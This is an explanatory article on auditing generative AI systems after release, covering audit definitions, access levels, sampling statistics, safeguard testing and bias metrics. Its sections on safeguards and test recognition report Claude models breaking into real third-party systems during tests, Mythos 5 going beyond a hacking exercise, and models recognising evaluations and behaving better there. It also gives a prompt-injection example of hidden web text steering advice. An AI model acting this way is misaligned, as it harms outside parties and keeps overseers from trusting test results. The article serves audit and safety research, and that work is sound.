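# Auditing generative AI systems after release: bias testing, reassessment and oversight of the auditors

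## What is an audit of a generative AI system in use?

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check of the system, or of the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria, with recorded findings. Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or code in response to requests; chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known kind. After a company releases such a system to the public, an audit can establish whether it still performs as the company claims, whether its safeguards (measures meant to prevent harm) still work, and whether it treats some groups of people worse than others.

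In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist and co-author of the 2026 book *Auditing AI*, traces the audit method to the 1960s, when social scientists tested whether employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws. An early case involving software concerned SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines developed in 1960. Rival airlines noticed their flights going missing from its search results and compiled the evidence. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned the practice.

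### A chatbot that changed after its trial

University researchers in the United States built Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. It was a closed system that used a decision tree to choose from answers people had written in advance. According to a news account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the researchers ran a clinical trial, checked in with users six months later and judged Tessa effective. In February 2022, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) began offering it to at-risk visitors to its website, but not to those it thought already had an eating disorder.

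Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that during 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a generative AI feature that let the chatbot compose new answers. In spring 2023 NEDA was closing its helpline and promoting Tessa, which probably changed who was using it. That May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried it. Tessa suggested that she lose one to two pounds a week and eat at a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took the chatbot down less than 24 hours after receiving her screenshots.

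An auditor who arrived that week would have needed only a browser to establish that Tessa gave diet advice and, with enough attempts, how often. The trial results would have been little help because they described an earlier, different system. They may not have shown that the earlier system was safe either. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* notes that even the supposedly rule-based Tessa contained a proprietary AI algorithm, and that it once responded to a user's list of self-criticisms by encouraging the user to keep recognising their "great qualities".

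It is harder to establish who changed what and who knew. Cass's founder told Michigan Public that NEDA's contract covered the upgrade, but NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the charity about it. There was also a dispute over an October 2022 complaint about Tessa steering people towards "healthy" snacks. Cass attributed this to the pre-written script, but a psychologist who had helped lead the original team denied writing it. An auditor could not settle either dispute by chatting with Tessa, but probably could with the contract, a version history and the conversation logs.

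### What separates an audit from other checks

Published definitions of an audit agree on most points and differ mainly on independence. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, require a named target, stated expectations, an aim of holding someone to account, and an auditor operationally separate from the engineers who built the system. A separate unit inside the same company can qualify. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, stresses how much power and independence that unit has, and would call a product team's check of its own work "evaluation" or "assurance". NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, says in *AI System Evaluations* (2024) that an audit should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance, its limitations and the controls around it. The agency also relays others' concerns about "audit-washing", the use of weak criteria to make a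 system look better than it is.

A benchmark evaluation is narrower than an audit, because it only runs a model through a fixed set of tasks and produces a score. An auditor may use that score as evidence, but still has to decide what score would be good enough for this use and check whether the tested model is the one the public uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safety and security audits of the most advanced developers. It distinguishes evaluation, which measures properties, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and the audits it proposes do both.

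Red-teaming means trying to provoke failures. In January 2024 a frustrated customer of the British parcel firm DPD did an amateur version of this by asking the company's chatbot to write a poem criticising DPD and then to swear. It did both. A successful attempt proves that a failure is possible but not how often it occurs, and an unsuccessful one may only mean that the attacker lacked skill or time.

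Continuous monitoring is the ongoing collection of signals from a running system, such as error rates, complaints or configuration changes. Brundage and colleagues want it partly to signal when a change could invalidate an earlier audit finding. Monitoring can be hard to distinguish from auditing, though. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) divides audits after release into "snapshot" audits, done once or at intervals, and "continuous" audits, which closely resemble monitoring because they track performance over time. In March 2026, the US standards agency NIST (2026) still listed how monitoring relates to auditing as an open question.

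### The model, the deployed system and the organisation

Mökander and colleagues' blueprint remains a useful way to sort out what an auditor is examining. It has three layers.

A *governance audit* examines the organisation that develops the model: its procedures, incentives, lines of responsibility and records of design choices. A *model audit* tests the trained model before anyone adapts it to a particular product. The suggested minimum is to test its performance, its robustness to unexpected input, and how easily someone could extract private training data from it. An *application audit* examines a product built on the model, in two parts. The first checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the developer intended for the model. The second looks only at the product's effects on users, groups and the environment.

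An application audit examines the deployed system, meaning the model together with its instructions, filters, tools and interface. The same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. A model audit of whatever Cass had added to Tessa might have found nothing wrong, since a 500-calorie deficit is ordinary advice in a general-purpose assistant. An application audit would have caught the problem if the auditor's criteria had reflected who was using Tessa.

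Each layer of auditing informs the others. Model auditors document limitations, and application auditors then check the product against them. Logs from products in use should inform the model's redesign, and governance auditors check that the developer has a way to use that feedback. Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for developers and use application audits more selectively. That priority is debatable given cases like Tessa, where the trouble arose in the application. Their scheme also leaves out governance audits of downstream companies, for feasibility reasons, so no layer would cover who at NEDA or Cass approved the upgrade.

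### Who audits, and what they can see

The field sorts auditors' access to a system into three levels. With *black-box access*, an auditor sends inputs and sees outputs, as any user does. With *grey-box access*, the auditor also sees some documents, logs or internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word or the intermediate reasoning it wrote before answering. With *white-box access*, the auditor can inspect the model's internals, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and its training records. Usage varies a little. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) uses "white-box" only for the model's inner workings and classes access to training data, documentation and internal test results as "outside-the-box".

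Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, match the levels to the people who usually hold them:

| Auditor | Typical access | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Internal teams | White-box | Checking training data and pipelines; in-house safety tests and red-teaming |
| Hired or trusted outside firms | Grey-box | Reviewing documentation and test methods; safety or fairness tests under controlled access |
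| Regulators | Grey-box or white-box | Checking compliance with safety, privacy and consumer rules; reviewing documents or logs |
| Researchers and civil society groups | Black-box | Probing inputs and outputs for bias and unsafe behaviour |
| Users | Black-box | Reporting failures met in everyday use |

The second row looks optimistic for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and that grey-box and white-box access was "highly limited". The last row also uses the word "audit" loosely. Maxwell's screenshots were decisive, but she had no written criteria and no sample, so her work was closer to an incident report, which ought to prompt an audit.

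Researchers define "internal" and "external" auditors differently. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if it has a contract with the company it examines, so a hired accounting firm is internal. Mökander and colleagues call the same firm external because its staff aren't the company's employees. Readers comparing claims about "external audits" need to know which definition is used, because a firm paid by the company it audits faces different pressures from a university lab with no contract.

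Outsiders can learn a good deal with black-box access. Metaxa's group compiled a reference set of abortion law across US states, collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions that real people might ask, and compared the two. Average accuracy was around 78%, but it ranged from 99% in Vermont to 44% in North Dakota, and tended to be much lower where the law was more restrictive. This design cannot show why accuracy varied. The cause could be thin training data, outdated sources or something else, and the company's own records would help identify it.

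Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum any audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. Whether auditors should get more access is disputed, and the answer depends partly on what the audit is meant to find out. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that safeguards on a released product can hide what the underlying model can do. An auditor measuring raw capability therefore wants a version without the safeguards, while one checking whether the public is safe wants the safeguards as users encounter them. The paper also argues that query limits can leave an auditor with too few results for sound statistics.

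### Why a chatbot is harder to audit than a credit score

Generative AI systems lack nearly all of the features that make a credit-scoring model easier to audit. A credit-scoring model takes a fixed set of facts about an applicant and returns a number, and the same application gets the same number unless someone changes the model. After a year or two, the lender also knows which of the applicants who got loans repaid them.

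People can type anything into a chatbot, so no test set can cover every input. These systems also usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer once and a bad one the next time. Rare failures therefore take many tests to find. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply once in every thousand conversations, an auditor who runs a thousand independent test conversations still has a 37% chance of seeing none (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 conversations. These figures hold only if the test conversations resemble real ones, which is often the most doubtful assumption.

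Auditors often have no agreed right answer to compare a system's output against. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often; the developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. The two sides were applying different definitions of fairness to the same data. COMPAS's predictions could still be checked against later events, but no later event will show whether a condolence letter or a summary of a political dispute was "correct". Mökander and colleagues note that even apparently simple standards such as truthfulness are hard to define for every context.

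One model also serves many purposes. Teachers use it to plan lessons and programmers use it to write software, so a single average for toxic language, for example, can hide poor results in one of those uses. Responsibility is also divided, because one company trains the model and many others adapt it. Courts may be less willing than engineers to accept this division. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and the tribunal rejected that argument.

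Companies also make updates that users never see. In early 2026 Olive, the shopping assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began telling customers about its "mother". Uri Gal, in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), reports the company's explanation that the lines came from scripts several years old; typing something like a birthdate had probably triggered them. Olive also got prices wrong, which Gal links to a different part of the system, a language model with a weak connection to current price data. Customers could not tell from the chat window that the two faults had different sources. By the end of June Woolworths Group (2026) was announcing an upgraded Olive that plans weekly meals and looks for savings, and iTnews' *Woolworths to remake its 'Everyday' chatbot into an agentic loyalty assistant* puts the whole transformation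 at around six months. An audit from March would have described a version that was about to be replaced. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and that every finding should state the conditions under which it remains valid.

### Why tests before release fall short

Brundage and colleagues point to safety problems that British and American government testers found and developers fixed before launch. Diakopoulos considers testing before release particularly necessary for rare or high-risk situations, where waiting for a real example would be reckless. Vadlamani and colleagues make the fullest case against relying on these tests alone, but in their position paper they give reasons and examples and don't measure how many failures appear only after launch.

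Their first reason is that tests usually cover too little of the system. A product combines several models with data feeds, other software and human decisions, and a benchmark run on one model is little help in finding faults in how these parts work together. Olive's pricing trouble fits this description well.

Conditions also change after testing. The mix of requests shifts, people adapt to what the system gives them, and someone finds a use that nobody planned for, as with Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot. Feedback between people and a system can amplify a bias that looked small at launch. Results can drift in these ways even if the model stays the same, and tests before release can't detect that drift.

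Commercial pressure makes both problems worse. Companies compete on release dates and on well-known benchmarks, which rewards doing well on the test itself. Vadlamani and colleagues cite examples of the consequences from outside AI, including Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal.

The same authors acknowledge difficulties specific to auditing after release. An auditor must decide which uses count as reasonable before blaming the system for what happened. Large audits need software to filter real conversations, and that software makes mistakes. The correct answers needed to check the system's outputs may arrive late or never. For these reasons, the authors want auditors to estimate the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit, and to say how uncertain the estimate is, instead of treating the result as a plain pass or fail. They would apply this across NIST's six categories of monitoring,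 which run from basic functioning to large-scale social impact. The approach is attractive for anything an auditor can count, such as wrong prices, but they admit that the field is still working out what the limit is for "safe".

Repairs are also harder, because the public is already using the system and retraining the whole model takes too long. NEDA and DPD both switched off their chatbots, which was the quickest correction available.

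## How does an audit check that a system works and its safeguards hold?

An auditor usually starts from a company's promise. Suppose a firm runs a general-purpose chat assistant that handles 10 million conversations a day, and its website promises that the assistant "does not give unsafe medical advice". Nobody can test that promise as worded, because it leaves open what counts as unsafe, for whom, and how many failures would break it.

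### Turning the claim into a criterion

The auditor first writes a rule that two people could apply to the same conversation and usually get the same answer. For medical advice, the rule might be that a conversation fails if a clinician, knowing only what the user typed, would expect someone who followed the assistant's advice to come to harm that ordinary professional advice would have avoided. This rule covers a wrong dose as well as false reassurance to someone describing a heart attack, which a list of forbidden statements would probably miss.

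The auditor also needs a tolerable failure rate, say one failing conversation in 10,000. It is best to choose it before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons to accept any result.

Vadlamani and colleagues point out that regulators have written down some fairness standards, whereas much safety work still assumes that people will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it. They suggest that usable safety criteria may have to be narrow and specific to a field, as in environmental and financial law. Medicine is probably one of the easier fields, since it already has dosing guidelines. The choice of criterion can decide an audit's result. In the dispute over whether COMPAS was biased, an auditing tool called AVOIR supported both sides' claims because each side used a different fairness criterion.

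### Fixing the version and the scope

A finding applies to one configuration of the system, so the auditor records the model version, hidden instructions, filters, tools, languages and dates. The auditor also decides which users' conversations to include, because the same answer can be more harmful to some users than to others. Tessa's diet advice was dangerous because it went to people seeking help with eating disorders.

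A test from July 2026 shows how much the configuration matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic, the US company that developed the model, reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

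That is 21% of runs, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The result is serious, but it applies to the model without its safeguards, and an auditor who quoted the 21% without saying so would mislead people.

Writing the configuration down isn't always enough either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Someone should have checked for a connection before the tests began by trying to load an outside web page.

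### What else "working" covers

The assistant has to do more than give sound medical advice to count as working. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring after release into six categories. The report, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops held in spring 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The questions and problems in this table come from the report, but the medical examples are invented.

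| Category | Question | Example | Gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | After an update, correct answers about doses fall from 97% to 91% | Few good sets of correct answers; no settled baselines or alarm thresholds; no systematic way to compare models; drift is hard to detect and long-term tracking is costly |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | The medicines database times out at busy hours and the assistant answers without it | Logs scattered across many machines; indirect costs, such as human labour, go untracked |
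| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Users take a cautious answer for a diagnosis and don't see a doctor | Little insight into who the users are, what they intend and how the system changes their behaviour; underused usage data; feedback is a burden to collect |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Hidden text on a web page gets the assistant to recommend one seller's supplement | Deceptive behaviour by the system is hard to detect |
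| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | The company keeps health details for longer than privacy law allows | Little tracking of terms-of-service violations; complicated, changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | After months of lukewarm answers, fewer people in a region get vaccinated | No settled measures of benefit; incident logs miss harm spread thinly over many people; effects of freely downloadable models are hard to follow |

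Other problems affect all six. The workshop participants had no trusted standards for monitoring methods and little visibility into the models they depended on. Companies did not share information about incidents well. Participants also described competitive pressure, high costs and a shortage of qualified staff. Some didn't know what they were supposed to do after spotting an anomaly. Privacy is another obstacle, since the logs an auditor most wants to read may include what people have told a chatbot about their health.

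Rao and colleagues noticed that people who worried about functionality mostly wanted to know how to measure it, while those who worried about compliance wanted to know what to measure. The medical audit fits the first pattern because its target is fairly clear, and the hard part is getting reliable answers to check against.

The report is limited as a guide to practice because it collects what practitioners and researchers said without measuring how common each problem is. Its literature search also stopped in June 2025, so some of the gaps in tools may have narrowed since.

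### What a clean sample can prove

An auditor would naturally start by scoring a random sample of real conversations from the company's logs, because random sampling is the only straightforward way to estimate how often the public encounters failures.

Suppose that clinicians score 3,000 randomly drawn conversations and find no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. To find out how far above, the auditor looks for the highest rate, *p*, at which a sample this clean would still turn up 5% of the time:

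(1 − *p*)^3,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

This is the 95% upper bound. It reverses the earlier calculation about one-in-a-thousand failures. If there are no failures in *n* conversations, the bound is roughly 3 divided by *n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

At 10 million conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day. The audit hasn't shown that these failures happen, but it can't rule them out. The assistant hasn't passed either, because the limit was one failure in 10,000 conversations and the sample only supports one in 1,000. To support the one-in-10,000 limit, the auditor would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. To support one in a million would take 3 million, which at two minutes each comes to 100,000 hours of reading, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

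If the clinicians had found three failures in the 3,000, the best estimate of the failure rate would be 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.02% to 0.29%, or between 2,000 and 29,000 failures a day. A report that gave only the 0.1% would hide most of the auditor's uncertainty.

The arithmetic also requires a random sample, independent failures and clinicians who notice every failure. Failures often cluster, for instance when one bad source document makes every answer about a drug wrong, so it makes sense to spread the sample over several weeks. If the clinicians catch only 80% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for a sample with no detected failures rises from 0.1% to about 0.125%.

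### Why rare harms need their own tests

Now suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is about a dose of medicine for a child, and the assistant gets 10% of these wrong. That is one failure in 10,000 conversations overall, so the assistant just about meets the limit while giving 1,000 wrong children's doses a day. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain about three such questions and have a 74% chance of containing no wrong doses.

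If the auditor instead wrote 300 questions about children's doses, about 30 of the answers would be wrong, enough to make the problem obvious. The auditor could take the questions from complaints, past incidents and calls to poison centres, then vary the wording and ask each one several times.

But designed tests can't replace the random sample. The 10% is a failure rate among questions the auditor wrote, and without the logs the auditor can't tell how often people ask such questions. The case is also a good reason to set a separate, stricter limit on the most serious errors.

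Anthropic's search for its four break-ins was a real search of this sort, on a much larger scale. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed three of them, which it had found by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests where it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The scan relied on an AI agent and missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic discovered this in August, while staff were assembling material to share with METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. The missed batch contained a fourth incident, from January.

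The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe or worse. A random sample of 3,000 of the 481 million transcripts would have had about a one in 40,000 chance of including any of the four.

Targeted searches can also miss incidents, as the missed batch shows. The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16. A stronger check is to plant a few hundred known failures among the logs and count how many the search finds.

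### Scoring, causes and the written finding

For the medical audit, two clinicians could score each conversation separately, without knowing which version of the assistant produced it, and a third could settle disagreements. The auditor should publish how often they disagreed, because frequent disagreement suggests the criterion is still too vague. An automated judge (an AI model that scores another system's outputs) can do the initial scoring for far more conversations, but the auditor then has to measure the judge's errors. The auditor also needs separate measures to check whether the assistant fails some groups of people more often than others.

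When a conversation fails, the auditor looks for the cause by changing one thing at a time. For example, the auditor checks whether a wrong dose persists with last month's instructions, or when the assistant can't search the web. If the error disappears when the medicines database is disconnected, the database or the link to it is probably the cause, and retraining the model would waste money.

This work usually takes more than black-box access. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams tried to detect a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

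The written finding might then read as follows:

> The audit covered version 4.2 in English text conversations with adults from 1 to 28 September. It found no failures in 3,000 randomly drawn conversations, but the true rate could be as high as 0.1%, so the sample is too small to show that the assistant meets the limit overall. The assistant gave wrong answers to 31 of 300 designed questions about children's doses (10%; 95% interval 7% to 14%), so it does not meet the claim for children's doses. The audit did not test voice, images or other languages.

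This is clumsier than a certificate, but a reader can see what the audit covered and which change to the assistant would make the finding out of date.

### Checking that a safeguard reduces harm

Suppose the company also has a filter that screens medical answers before users see them. An auditor can quickly confirm that the filter exists by reading the documentation and looking at the settings, but this is little evidence that it works, or even that it runs everywhere it should. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier in its classifiers (filters that screen what goes into or comes out of a model). According to the commentary, Anthropic then retroactively worsened its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. During the gap, an auditor who checked only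 whether Anthropic had classifiers would presumably have concluded that it did.

To measure the filter's effect, the auditor runs the same requests with it on and with it off, in a closed environment where nothing can reach the public. If 1,000 requests likely to draw out dangerous advice produce 120 harmful answers with the filter off and 30 with it on, the filter has prevented three-quarters of the harmful answers. If they had produced only two with the filter off, it could have done little good, however well designed it was.

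The auditor also needs a set of legitimate requests that resemble the dangerous ones. Suppose the filter blocks good answers to 35 out of 1,000 ordinary health questions. Whether this is acceptable depends on how common each type of request is. If the assistant gets 2,000 of the risky requests and 300,000 ordinary health questions a day, the filter prevents 180 harmful answers and wrongly blocks 10,500 good ones. Some of these blocks may themselves do harm, for example when a parent asks at night how much paracetamol a feverish child can have.

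Whether 180 is worth 10,500 depends on how bad the harmful answers are, so no calculation can settle it. The auditor's job is to give both numbers to whoever has to decide. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer publishing the first number.

Safeguards also overlap. If the model has learned in training to refuse most of the requests that the filter would catch, switching off the filter alone will change little, and the filter may look useless even though it serves as a backup. The auditor can switch off each safeguard in turn and then all of them together. The test requests also need to include some from people trying hard to get round the filter, since it may stop only careless users.

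### When the model recognises the test

All these tests rely on the system responding to a test conversation as it would to a real one. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so these models may behave differently in ordinary use.

A model that recognises tests can greatly weaken an audit's statistics. Suppose the auditor runs 3,000 test conversations made to resemble real ones and sees no failures, but the model recognises 60% of them as tests and always behaves well in those, whatever it would do with a real user. Only the other 1,200 conversations are then evidence about real use, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.25%. If the model recognises every test, a clean result is no evidence about real use. The auditor usually doesn't know what percentage the model recognises. Counting how often it mentions the test in its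 written reasoning gives only a minimum, because a model can presumably recognise a test without writing about it.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI replayed the scenario from the Mythos 5 incident with several models. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they remarked more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' lower attack rate. Both explanations predict fewer attacks in a test, so telling them apart would take scenarios that the newer models don't recognise as tests.

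AISI also found that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though, when asked separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. Auditors who only ask a system how it would behave may therefore miss harmful behaviour.

Random samples of real conversations largely avoid the problem, which is another reason to want the logs.

### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

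The hardest claims to audit are about harms that haven't happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026, up from its previous rating of "very low".

Anthropic's argument is a chain of eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do damage unnoticed. Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in some situations. It lists as one limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

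*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) presents METR's October assessment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators. In effect, the reviewers checked Anthropic's argument and its account of the evidence, without sampling or testing of the kind the medical audit would involve.

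METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good aims. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reasons for the verdict matter more than the verdict itself. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do enough damage, it can be expected to rise as they become more capable, and keeping it low will mean relying on the safeguards more than METR thought the evidence could justify. METR's doubt about detection raises the same problem as the planted failures, because finding little sign of trouble is weak evidence if the same methods might find just as little when the trouble is real.

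The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So a careful outsider with only the public report would probably have rated the monitoring too highly, and still can't check whether METR interpreted the withheld examples correctly.

METR had already accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions while rejecting the case for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an earlier Risk Report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. It found significant problems with a staff survey that Anthropic relied on, including a missing response that Anthropic had counted as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because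 of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

One could object that reviews like these aren't audits, since nobody had a criterion of the "one in 10,000" kind to apply. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a broader version of this point about the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't usually make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Cotra thinks it is therefore premature to talk of "auditing" this risk. That seems right about the measurement, although METR's review did give readers a useful second opinion on which parts of Anthropic's argument the conclusion depended on.

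Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after receiving the company's comments and kept its conclusions.

METR had much more access for a separate project, a November report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked why Anthropic had redacted parts of the November report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied publicly for the company on 4 December that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers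 move faster. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not show the committee the unredacted text, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

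## How do auditors measure bias in text and decisions?

The medical assistant from the earlier example could stay within its overall limit on unsafe advice and still give worse advice to some groups of people than to others. An auditor has to compare groups to detect this, and the right comparison depends on what might be unequal.

A system can make unequal decisions, such as shortlisting fewer women than men for a job. It can also serve some people worse than others, as when a chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in a dialect. Its content can be stereotyped or slanted, such as stories in which nearly every doctor is a man. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) associates harm from unfair allocation with systems that make decisions, and harm from misrepresentation with systems that generate content. But one generative system can both make decisions and generate content.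 *What We Learned Auditing Sophisticated AI for Bias* (Hall, 2022) noted that many organisations were already scanning CVs with language models.

| What may be unequal | Example | Possible test | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | A CV screener shortlists fewer women | Records of real decisions, or the same CV under two names | Selection rates, and error rates if anyone later learns which decisions were right |
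| Quality of service | A chatbot gets more dosing questions wrong when they are in dialect | The same questions in two dialects, with known answers | Error rates |
| Content | Reference letters praise men's ability and women's warmth | Questions that invite a stereotyped answer, or blind scoring of generated text | Share of stereotyped answers, or average ratings |

Bias in text can lead to bias in decisions. Raman, Shen and colleagues, in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, give the example of speech recognition, which makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a court uses it for transcripts, the mistakes enter the official record and may affect rulings. An auditor who tested only the transcription would find the higher error rate but miss any effect on rulings.

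Data on a tool's decisions leaves out people who couldn't apply. Hall describes "screenout", where a disabled applicant can't see the screen or the voice software can't recognize their speech. The tool's decisions could be balanced across all completed applications even when this happens, so someone has to try the interface to find the problem.

Content is the hardest of these to judge because, as Maghool and Ceravolo rightly argue, bias only has meaning relative to some reference. Suppose nine in ten nurses in a country are women, and so are nine in ten of the nurses an image generator draws. The pictures match the workforce but are far from an even split, and the auditor has to say which of these was the target. Counting offensive words doesn't work well either. Raman and colleagues point out that a model "de-biased" to avoid racist language may be useless for finding the clauses in old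 property deeds that barred people of certain races from living on the property.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

For decisions, the simplest measure is the *selection rate*, the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a CV screener shortlists 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

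The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, has applied a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule* to these ratios since 1978. Under its guidelines, officials generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, and it would have been 0.78 if the screener had shortlisted one fewer of them.

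A difference of one person shouldn't decide much, so the auditor also asks whether chance could explain the gap. The usual test divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect in it. The screener shortlisted 45% of all 200 applicants, so:

z = (0.50 − 0.40) / √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.4

If the screener treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 16% of the time. Statisticians usually call a gap statistically significant only if that probability is below 5%, which means a z above 1.96. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same rates, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but z is about 4.5, and chance would produce such a gap roughly once in 140,000 audits.

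The smaller result does not rule out bias against women. The 95% interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the data are about as consistent with serious bias as with none. The auditor needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between rates of 50% and 40%.

Under the EEOC's guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still indicate adverse impact if the gap is significant both statistically and in practice, and a ratio below 0.8 may not if the numbers are small. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, officials may look at a longer period or at results from the same procedure elsewhere. An auditor who reports only whether the ratio is above 0.8 leaves out these considerations.

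The impact ratio also works badly when nearly everyone gets the favourable outcome. If a bank's chatbot correctly helps 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, which looks fine. But the chatbot fails the second group five times as often (10% against 2%). For quality of service, it is usually better to compare failure rates.

Pooling different decisions can mislead as well. Suppose one screener handles applications for two jobs:

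| Job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 48 of 80 (60%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Office | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Both together | 52 of 100 (52%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

Women do better than men in each job, yet their overall impact ratio is 0.63 because most of them applied for the job that was harder to get. This is Simpson's paradox, which Maghool and Ceravolo cite as a reason the choice of subgroups can determine an audit's result. Here the separate ratios for each job look like the fairer test of the screener. The overall ratio would matter more if the employer's software had also chosen which job advertisement each person saw.

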